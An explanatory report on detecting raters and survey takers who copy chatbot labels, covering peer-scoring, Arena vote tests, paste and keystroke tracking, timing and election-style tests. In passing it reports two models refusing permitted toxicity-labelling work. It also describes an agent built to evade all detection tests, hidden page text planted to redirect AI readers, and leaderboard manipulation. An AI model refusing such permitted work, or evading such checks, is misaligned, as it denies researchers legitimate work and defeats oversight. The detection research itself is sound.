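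Nobody knew which of the original raters, if any, had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with three kinds of simulated cheats. AI copiers submitted a language model's label on every item. Random cheats drew labels according to how common each one was in the dataset. Biased cheats gave the most common label 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. In the main tests, the requester used the same model as the copiers but generated its own answers.

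The table shows the average AUC on the preference data. The four baselines are simple agreement, correlated agreement, the Dawid and Skene model, and a cruder way to account for AI that counts agreement only when both raters contradict the requester's AI.

| AI that the cheats copied | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid and Skene | Agreement against the AI | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
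| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The conditioned score was far better than the baselines when the cheats copied GPT-4. In a tenth of those trials, the AUC of every baseline fell to 0.45 or lower, which is worse than guessing, while the corresponding threshold for the conditioned score was 0.77. But when the cheats copied the other four models, the Dawid and Skene model did as well as the conditioned score or better.

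A likely reason is that GPT-4's preferences were close to people's. Before conditioning, its labels had more in common with a human's than two experts' labels had with each other. Raters who copied the weaker models probably disagreed with everyone else often enough to stand out as bad raters. This favours the conditioned score, since cheats today can use much better models than GPT-4.

The results for toxicity labels were less dramatic but more consistent. With GPT-4 copiers, the conditioned score's AUC was 0.91 and the best baseline's was 0.89. With the other models, the conditioned score's AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, while no baseline exceeded 0.75.

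Even in the GPT-4 preference test, some of the original raters scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these raters may have had unusually hard items or been cheating themselves. If some were cheating, the measured AUC is probably too low, because they were counted as honest. An AUC of 0.85 still means that a random cheat outranks a random honest rater 15% of the time, which is a lot if someone could lose their job over a low score.

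The simulated cheats were also easier to catch than many real ones would be. Every AI copier submitted the AI's answer unchanged on every item. A contractor who labels some items carefully and pastes the rest into a chatbot would score somewhere between the careful raters and the copiers.

### Which AI did the cheats use?

The method works best if the requester uses the same AI as the copiers. When Zhang and colleagues used a different model, the copiers' labels often still had much in common with the honest raters' labels after conditioning.

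Their solution is to calculate the score separately for each AI that cheats might be using and keep each rater's lowest result. Honest raters should do reasonably well every time, while a copier should do badly when the requester checks for the model they used. The researchers tested this with cheats who chose at random between two models, both of which the requester also used. It was the most reliable of the methods they compared, but the test doesn't show what happens when the requester leaves out the model a cheat is using. A cheat could also change the AI's answers by telling it, for instance, to favour short replies.

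Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to be less serious if every cheat uses a different model, since the cheats' labels will not reinforce one another and older methods can spot them as outliers. That depends on the models giving different answers. If leading models come to give similar answers, cheats who use different models will look alike, but the requester will also find it easier to choose a model that resembles the ones the cheats used.

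Using the right model doesn't remove all of the overlap, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. On items where GPT-4 is unsure, two copiers may both receive a B while the requester receives an A. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of labels by adding up the absolute differences between actual and chance frequencies. This total is 0.44 for the honest raters in the table above. After conditioning on GPT-4's preferences, it was 0.256 for two GPT-4 copiers and 0.225 for two people.

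This breaks one of the conditions for the method's guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest score, at least against cheats who mix honest labels with copied or random ones. The proof requires that, after conditioning, two honest raters have more in common than two copiers do, and more than a copier and an honest rater do. The first condition failed only for GPT-4 on preference data. The score still performed well there, probably because copiers made up at most a fifth of the raters, so the method mostly compared them with honest people. If most raters copied GPT-4, honest raters could end up with lower scores than the copiers.

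The five models are also old. All date from 2024 or earlier, and three are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Zhang and colleagues left out Gemini and LLaMA because both refused to answer questions about toxicity. Newer models might be easier to detect if they answer more consistently, or harder if their judgements are closer to people's. The researchers also warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, what human raters share beyond the AI's answer may reflect a common mistake rather than the truth.

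### Blending human and AI judgement

The guarantee doesn't cover raters who combine their own label with the AI's, and Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which doing so raises their scores. Suppose two honest raters both call 20% of items safe and 70% harmful, and disagree on the rest. If each instead answers "harmful" whenever their own label or the AI's is "harmful", they agree on every item and score higher than they would by answering honestly. The example requires an unusual relationship between the raters' opinions and the AI's labels, and both raters have to follow the same rule. The researchers prove that such examples exist whenever conditioning leaves some correlation between the copied labels, and in their data some correlation always remained.

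A more ordinary kind of blending may matter more. Suppose a rater reads both answers, checks what a chatbot thinks and overrules it only when they feel sure. In the group where the AI says A, an honest rater would say B on 30% of items. This rater says B on only 15%, but a colleague agrees on nearly all of those (13% of all items). The rater scores 0.17, compared with 0.22 for a fully honest rater and 0.11 for one who copies the AI on a random half of items. This rater relies on the AI as often as the half-copier but scores higher because their independent answers are on the clearest items.

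Whether this counts as cheating depends on the contract. Zhang and colleagues hope that later work can separate harmful copying from productive use of AI. For now, the score is better understood as a measure of how much a rater adds to what the AI already provides. An honest rater who shares the AI's tastes adds very little and will score near zero, and an honest rater whose tastes differ from everyone else's may also score near zero. A requester might reasonably stop buying labels from either, but the score would be poor evidence that they had broken any rules.

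### When raters share no items

Other researchers have looked for ways to assess raters who have no items in common. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference labels often have no true answer, since people can legitimately want different things. It proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, and models a careless rater as someone who sometimes flips a coin. Such a rater will often contradict their earlier answers, but someone who asks the same chatbot twice will usually get the same answer, and may look more consistent than an honest person.

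Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ordinary users who choose between two answers to their own questions. They suggest taking the two answers from models of different strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user should choose it with probability

0.5 + η × (0.7 − 0.5)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin-flipper to 1 for a careful reader. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time would have an η of about 0.5. This assumes that different users' questions favour the stronger model equally, and the requester has to find the 70% figure separately, for example by having experts judge a few dozen answers. A rater who copied a good chatbot would probably also favour the stronger model, and so would look attentive.

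### The Chatbot Arena test

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for anomalous users. Visitors write their own questions, so the test compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models.

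Each vote receives a p-value, which is low if few earlier users voted the same way:

p = (1 + number of earlier votes on this pair that were at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes on this pair)

A vote for the second model in the pair counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. Suppose 199 of 999 earlier users preferred the second model. A new vote for it gets a p-value of 200/1,000, or 0.2. A vote for the first model gets a p-value of 1, because every earlier vote was at least 0. The formula as printed can therefore flag only votes for the second model. Someone who always voted for the first model in the database's ordering would never look suspicious, however unpopular their choices were.

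The test combines a user's votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. After j votes, it calculates

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. It does this at five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes, so that a cheat can't plan around the checks. To allow for making five checks, it divides the significance level, α, by five. Ten votes with a p-value of 0.2 give an M of 32.2. The cut-off is about 35.0 when α is 0.1 and about 30.6 when α is 0.3, so only the looser setting would flag this user.

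To try out the test, the researchers picked 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless questions, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. The conference version of *Chatbot Arena* gives the full results:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users flagged (sensitivity) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Normal users flagged (false alarm rate) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
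| Flags that were correct (precision) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 21 of 29 (72%) |

The "90% true positive" rate in the paper's text matches the test's precision at the stricter setting, meaning that about 90% of the users it flagged were anomalous. A reader could easily mistake this for the share of anomalous users the test caught, but at that setting it missed nearly half of them. The precision would also be much lower on a website where most users are normal.

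With 25 people in each group, these rates are all rough. The researchers chose the anomalous users by their questions, so the trial measured whether people who type nonsense also vote strangely. It didn't include anyone who asked sensible questions and let another chatbot choose the winner. The average visitor had cast fewer than three votes, which gives the test very little data. Paid raters usually produce many more labels, so the test might work better on them.

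Other voting sites have adopted similar tests. *SciArena* (2025), which compares AI answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same test. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks models that generate 3D objects, tests whether each user's votes depart from the consensus and flags those with a p-value below 0.00001. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. If users differed from the consensus only by chance, that cut-off would flag about one account in 100,000, so the flagged users almost certainly did vote differently, though they may just have had unusual tastes. The paper reports "99.75% user authenticity", but with 31 accounts flagged the figure should be 99.62%, and neither figure accounts for cheats the test missed.

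Chatbot Arena's developers and outside researchers later studied a more serious threat. Their 2025 paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which model had written an answer. In simulations, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking.

The researchers proposed a new test that calculates how likely a normal user would be to cast a particular series of votes. It could detect attackers who always voted for their favourite model and chose at random when that model was absent. But attackers could easily avoid detection by following the published ranking instead of choosing at random. Adding random errors to the published ranking would expose some of these attackers, but would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. AI-copied labels pose a similar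 problem for peer scoring, because a rater who copies a good chatbot's answers can match popular opinion without intending to.

It isn't clear whether Arena still uses its 2024 test. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed statistical methods and optional logins among its planned defences. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, doesn't mention the test. In the 2025 collaboration, the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA checks to their existing limits on how fast people could vote. These measures make it more expensive to run many fake accounts, but an attacker with enough money could still hire real people to vote.

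## A second rival approach: watching how the work is done

Digit tests and peer scores use only the labels, so they can't distinguish an honest rater who shares a chatbot's tastes from someone who copied its answers. Because the fraud lies in how the second person produced the labels, another approach is to collect evidence during the work, such as typing, pasting, switching between browser tabs, timing, network addresses and identity checks.

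Watching how the work is done is attractive because attempts to judge finished work have gone badly. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked language models whether AI had written people's survey answers. In the four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, GPT-3.5 attributed an average of 6% of answers to AI, and GPT-4 attributed 42%.

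Attention checks, such as "select 'strongly agree' to show you're reading this", are an older safeguard. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 preference judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent had passed 99.8% of the attention checks in online surveys.

### Copying and pasting

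Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and written questions. A script on the page recorded keystrokes, mouse activity, tab switches, timing and whatever people copied or pasted. The researchers flagged anyone who did at least one of the following:

- copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere
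- pasted text at least once for every written question, which can catch someone who gave a chatbot a screenshot
- pasted leftovers from a chatbot's interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT"
- admitted to using AI when the survey asked at the end.

Looser rules would have flagged far more people. Excluding the group that couldn't paste, about 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% did so on a single page.

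The five groups came from Mechanical Turk and from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies.

| Group | Platform | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Asked not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

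Asking people not to use AI may have helped, but the fall from 8% to 0% was from four people to none and wasn't statistically significant. The last figure in the table comes from a separate manual review, because the main rules depend on pasting. Disabling pasting didn't produce good data either, since about 29% of that group gave useless written answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

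Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI. They wrote their rules after inspecting the responses, then found the rules caught everyone they had suspected. This shows that the rules match the researchers' suspicions, which could be wrong. Two people who read the written answers disagreed with the rules about 17 participants.

The gap between the platforms is still hard to dismiss. Both groups took the same survey, so if the rules often flagged honest people, they should have flagged more than 8% on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group, but none of the Prolific group, also had closely related network addresses, which may mean that some of the Mechanical Turk workers were working together.

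### Could this person have typed this answer?

Asher and colleagues, in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, added a stronger check. They analysed three studies run on Prolific from May to July 2025, with 928 participants. Their tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers. They then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer to see whether those keystrokes could have produced it. This confirmed that about 9% of participants had submitted text from somewhere else, despite measures to deter cheating.

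If someone submits a 600-character answer after pressing 20 keys, we can tell they didn't type it all without judging its style. But the text could have come from a chatbot, another person or the participant's own notes, so Asher and colleagues call such answers consistent with AI assistance or other outsourcing. Outsourcing seems more likely than notes, because these participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, and they outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The manual check covered only people the tool had flagged, so it can't show how many cheaters the tool missed.

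### Tests with known AI

To measure sensitivity, researchers need some responses that they know came from AI. Prolific created such a set to test its authenticity check, which looks for signs that an AI agent is operating the browser. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes how five agents each completed a survey 25 times. One was an agent that Prolific had designed to avoid detection. The check caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

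| Method | AI surveys caught | Human surveys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's authenticity check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |

Prolific built the tool and funded the study, and Gordon works there. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because the company hasn't made the tool available to outside researchers. The human participants also had the highest approval ratings on the platform, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise as genuine. Even if they were typical, zero false alarms in 124 surveys is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%.

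An independent study supports the general result. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) had 211 people take a survey in person, so they knew these participants were human. They tried twelve tests and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, and none failed the typing test. Commercial agents working alone failed every time. When a person helped the agent, detection fell to 67% for one product, though a flaw in the survey design may have contributed.

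An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it for profit. This is less reassuring for labelling, where pay could come close to the agent's running cost. The agent took 22.5 minutes, and a worker would earn about $5.60 in that time at the $15 an hour that the Communications Workers of America found among US data workers.

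Both studies mainly tested agents that operate the browser themselves. A rater who reads a chatbot's verdict and then enters it by hand will still produce human mouse movements. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to help them answer.

### What remains when the rater only clicks

Raters choose A or B by clicking, so there are no keystrokes to compare with an answer and no reason to paste anything. A rater who copies both answers into a chatbot still produces a copy event and probably a tab switch, but one who consults a chatbot on another device produces neither. Copying also has a more plausible innocent explanation in labelling than in an opinion survey, since a careful rater may need to look up a factual claim.

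Tab switches alone are a poor guide. Xu and Malkin found that flagging people with a high number of switches gave the same result as their main rules for 79.9% of the 199 participants in this analysis. But the main rules flagged only 46 people, so calling everyone honest would have agreed with them 76.9% of the time.

Click paths can help reveal copying when the rater copies from something on the platform. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) grouped forecasters by the pages they viewed. Members of one group often submitted the exact number shown in a chart of everyone's average forecast, and viewing only the ratings and that chart was a sign of this behaviour. A labelling company can't see a rater use a chatbot outside its platform in this way. It might notice that a rater never opened the second answer, but honest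 raters sometimes decide after reading very little.

Hidden instructions work on multiple-choice questions too. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues put transparent text on the page instructing any AI that read it to choose an unlikely option. A labelling company could do the same with a few items, but this would catch only raters whose AI read the hidden text.

Some jobs, such as OpenAI's Project Lily, also require a written explanation, which keystrokes can help to check. But the explanation and the label may have different origins. A rater might judge honestly and ask a chatbot to tidy up the English, or click at random and ask it to invent a reason. There is some evidence of careless clicking in Xu and Malkin's survey, where 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, even though all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it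 correctly. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference may be due more to the platform than to AI.

Identity checks don't depend on typing. Prolific requires new participants to show their face on video and matches it to a government ID. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting identities, device checks and account histories make it much harder to run AI agents on such platforms. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their argument is plausible for large groups of fake accounts, and repeated face checks might also expose a sold account. But a verified person can still copy a chatbot's labels.

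### What timing can add

Very fast work is a common warning sign. OpenAI's instructions to reviewers included it, and in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their written data gave it as a clue. Yet Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were slower than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the platforms may again explain it, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early. Speed is more useful for detecting random clickers and crude scripts, which don't need time to read.

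A better test might ask whether a rater slows down on difficult items. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard psychological theory called the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence, which ends when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. The chance of choosing A follows the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If v is the strength of the preference for A and b is the threshold, 2bv takes the place of the gap in scores, and

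Average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

With b set to 1, a rater with almost no preference takes about 1 unit of time. When v is 2, the rater chooses A 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units. An honest rater should therefore decide about twice as fast on an obvious comparison as on a toss-up. A script that waits a fixed or random time before each click would not show this pattern. If a rater consults a chatbot, the time might depend more on the length of the text and how fast the chatbot replies.

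None of these studies tested this as a way to catch cheats, and it would be hard to do well. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that response times also depend on a person's usual speed and the complexity of the task, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own answers. Even then, a long pause may mean a hard choice, a long answer or an interruption. Response-time data is also scarce because, as Echenique and colleagues point out, the standard preference datasets don't record it.

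A recent false alarm shows how timing evidence can mislead. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants responding to targets on a screen. They expected human reaction times to have a long tail of slow responses, to vary more when the average was slower, and to be related from one trial to the next. Several participants' times lacked some of these features, so the researchers suspected bots.

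Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team conceded that their markers weren't enough to show that bots were present, but maintained that bots could do such tasks. Like several of the election analysts, the team hadn't first tried their test on data known to be clean.

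### Privacy and the burden on workers

WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log only how people enter text, such as whether they type or paste, and never sensitive information. Such a log could identify suspicious responses, but perhaps not show whether the rater cheated. Xu and Malkin saw "Ask ChatGPT" only because they recorded what people pasted. A more detailed record can clear an innocent rater as well as expose cheating, so protecting workers from false accusations may require monitoring them more closely.

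Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. This is a small intrusion in a five-minute survey, but a contractor may label for hours every day on a home computer that also displays private messages. Tighter controls can also make honest work harder. A ban on copying would slow down a rater who checks facts, and someone who drafts explanations in another program could appear to be cheating.

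Keeping the tests secret creates another conflict. The only agent that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests never caught was designed by someone who knew the tests, and they advise researchers to keep changing the tests so that cheats can't prepare. But if a company won't describe its test, raters can't easily contest a flag, and outside researchers can't measure how often the test is wrong.

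## Would the election tests work on labels?

No published study appears to have applied an election test to preference or safety labels. We can only infer how well the tests would work, using their design, research on how people rate, and a 2016 dispute over a similar test for faked survey interviews.

### Digits and round numbers

Last-digit tests are meant to detect totals that people made up, and a dishonest rater never makes up a total. A single choice between A and B has no digits to test. An investigator could count the "harmful" labels in each batch and test the digits of those totals, but software produces the totals by adding up clicks, even when the clicks are dishonest or automated.

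Ratings from 0 to 100 have digits, but honest people favour round numbers. In *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), crowdworkers scored how relevant documents were to a search. Multiples of 10 made up 60% of their scores, and 41% of all scores were 0 or 100. The habit was weaker in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), where 35% of truthfulness scores were multiples of 10. If people used every number equally often, the figure would be about 11%.

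Suppose an honest rater gives 500 ratings with these last digits (the numbers are invented):

| Last digit | Observed | Expected | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 50 | 128 |
| 5 | 90 | 50 | 32 |
| Each of the other eight | 35 | 50 | 4.5 (36 for all eight) |

The total is 196, far above the threshold of 16.9, so the last-digit test flags this rater. A script that picks random whole numbers from 1 to 100 would pass about 95% of the time. Beber and Scacco assume that honest officials don't round their counts, and that assumption fails badly for ratings.

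We could reverse the test and flag raters who round too little. That would catch the random script, but also an honest person who likes fine distinctions. It would probably miss many AI-copied ratings, because AI models often give round numbers too. When a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 in *CBEval* (2024), it favoured multiples of 5. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), AI judges scored answers on unusual scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of the scores were 7.0.

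A rater who asks a chatbot to pick any number instead of judging the answer may leave the opposite pattern. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions almost never chose multiples of 10 when picking from a range up to 100. The digits therefore depend on what the rater asked the AI to do. A better clue might be the score a particular model gives most often, such as 65 out of 100 in *CBEval*, but the investigator would have to know which model the rater used.

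Tests for whole-number percentages are meant to detect people working towards a target. A labelling company that has promised 90% agreement between raters has such a target, and its managers might invent a figure to meet it. But the customer could check that figure more directly by asking for the individual labels.

### Runs of identical labels

The ballot-order test from Vlasikha is easier to adapt, at least for preference labels where the software shuffles the two answers. If an honest rater picks A half the time, the chance that they pick A 15 or more times in a row during 200 comparisons is at most about 0.3%, according to Podlazov and Makarov's formula.

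Using the test still requires some knowledge of how honest labelers behave. If they choose the first answer 60% of the time because they read it first, the upper limit rises to 3.5%. The test also can't detect labelers who copy a chatbot's choices, because shuffling spreads the chatbot's preferred answers between A and B just as it does a person's.

### Tasks completed and agreement with an AI

A fingerprint plot uses two numbers for each polling station, turnout and the winner's vote share. For raters, the obvious substitutes are the number of tasks completed and the rate of agreement with a particular AI. Copying that AI's answers could raise both, as ballot stuffing does. The invented rater below labels 400 items honestly and then copies a chatbot for another 300. The copied labels match the answers the investigator gets from the chatbot only 95% of the time because the chatbot doesn't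 always give the same answer.

| | Labels | Labels that match the AI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| Copied work | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Total | 700 | 545 | 78% |

A fast, skilled and honest rater could also complete 700 tasks and agree with the AI on 78% of them, and would then appear at the same point on the plot.

Honest election results have more structure than honest rater data. Turnout can't exceed the number of registered voters, and in many countries most polling stations have similar turnout. The number of tasks a rater completes depends on their free hours and how much work the platform offers. A platform may also give more tasks to raters it trusts, who may be the ones who agree most often with a good model. Task counts and agreement with the model would then rise together without any cheating, just as Republican enthusiasm could raise both turnout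 and Trump's share in Pennsylvania. A version of eforensics for raters would probably have the same weakness Kim found in the original, whose estimates depended on the shape of the data rather than on fraud.

There is evidence that careful people often agree with AI, which makes this problem worse. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Three PhD students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 AI models followed the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the students less. A crowdworker who became more attentive might therefore look more like an AI. However, the three students were the researchers themselves, and sorting political texts by written rules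 leaves less room for taste than choosing between two chatbot answers.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one member of a group at a time with GPT-4o mini. They measured the group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Task | All human | One person replaced by AI | One person replaced by random labels |
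|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Judging political statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

On films, the AI passed a statistical test of equivalence with a person. It failed on political statements, but the alphas were almost identical, and such a test can fail because the data are noisy. The AI did differ visibly from people by avoiding "true" and "false" and staying near the middle of the scale. An investigator might look for that pattern, although a rater could easily tell the chatbot to be more decisive.

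The plot might still reveal extreme cases. If most raters agree with a chatbot on 55–80% of a set of difficult comparisons and one rater agrees with it on 97% of 700, that rater is like a polling station with a unanimous vote. The comparisons have to be difficult because almost everyone may agree with the chatbot on easy ones.

### When the platform supplies the AI's answer

A rater may also move towards an AI's labels without breaking any rules, because some labelling tools suggest answers and ask a person to check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw suggestions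 from GPT-4 or Llama, and others saw none.

Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The unaided crowd applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while a crowd that saw suggestions applied it to 19.

Crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took an average of 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as before. An investigator who expected AI-influenced labels to come from hurried, inattentive people would have missed almost all of these labels.

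The effect on speed may depend on the task. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked an AI's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text. When the researchers hid the AI's labels, agreement with those labels fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. This is weak evidence because only two people took part, but together the studies give little reason to expect AI help to change working speed in any particular direction.

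Schroeder and colleagues also point out that shared suggestions increase agreement between raters. A company that adds a suggestion feature could therefore see high agreement with the AI, high agreement among raters and a sudden change in the labels on the same day. An investigator should check what the raters were shown on screen before suspecting anyone.

### Early and late batches

The invented rater with 700 labels looks ordinary overall, but their agreement with the AI changes suspiciously over time. If they started copying the AI after the 400th task, agreement jumped from 65% to 95% at that point. The gap is about 11 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. But if they had copied on scattered tasks from the start, agreement wouldn't have jumped, and comparing earlier labels with later ones wouldn't reveal the copying.

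Late batches can differ for innocent reasons, as Bolivia's late tally sheets did. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) collected labels in two rounds. After the first, it removed several poor performers identified with the Dawid and Skene model and changed the number of people who labelled each item. The second round might well show more agreement even if nobody cheated in either.

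Instructions can change too. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of rules increased agreement both among people and between people and AI models. A company that improves its guidelines might therefore see the same rise in agreement with AI that it would expect if raters were copying AI answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could also affect raters' state and shift their judgements. It presents this effect as plausible but not established, and says companies should test for it.

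Some of these explanations are easy to separate. Suppose "harmful" labels rise from 20% in an early batch to 35% in a late one. The company can take 100 early items, 20 of which were labeled harmful, and mix them into the late batch. If raters now call 21 of them harmful, the newer items are probably worse and the raters haven't changed much. If they call 35 harmful, the raters' standard has shifted. The company can then check whether the shift came from one rater or from everyone, which would suggest new instructions or software.

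### Is there a null model of honest rating?

After decades of elections, analysts still have no null model they can rely on everywhere. The Venice Commission (2018), an advisory body of the Council of Europe, concluded that fraud tests have unknown false positive and false negative rates, partly because the tests depend on probability models of clean elections.

The obvious null model for preference labels is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. In their statistical review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that the standard version assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences. Real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Researchers can add a number for each rater that measures how closely their choices follow the shared preferences, but a low number could mean that the rater is careless, is dishonest or prefers different answers.

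Raters also disagree with themselves, and not always at random. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of 683 such pairs. One rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100.

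PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. One pair was about making a nuclear reactor more powerful while overriding its safety systems, and a rater scored one version 100 and the other 0. Across the three pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons.

These errors don't look random, so combining many raters would do less to cancel them out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A company that treated inconsistency as a sign of cheating would therefore end up with a stricter safety standard, perhaps without noticing. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether the filtered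 labels would train a better model.

They reject laziness as a full explanation, since inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits also explained little or none of the variation. The difference in harm scores may partly come from how people use the scale. Someone who scores almost everything between 90 and 100 will rarely contradict themselves by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. A script that always enters 95 would be perfectly consistent, so a consistency filter would keep it and remove honest people.

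A sample of labels known to be honest would help more than a better formula. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of choice blindness (people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice), tested whether researchers could detect corrupted preference labels from their effect on reward models. One method worked even when only 10% of labels were corrupt. But the methods required either several trained models or a clean dataset for comparison, and companies usually have neither.

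No general null model of honest rating exists yet, and one that works for every task seems unlikely, but companies can build narrower ones. When the order of answers is shuffled, we know how often each answer should appear as A, and a clean sample from one project can show how often that project's raters disagree.

### The near-duplicate dispute

Survey researchers have already argued over a test much like those a labelling company might use. An interviewer paid per completed questionnaire can copy a genuine interview and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, searched for such near-duplicates. Like labels, most survey answers are bounded, and copied answers can pass a Benford test because a real person gave the originals.

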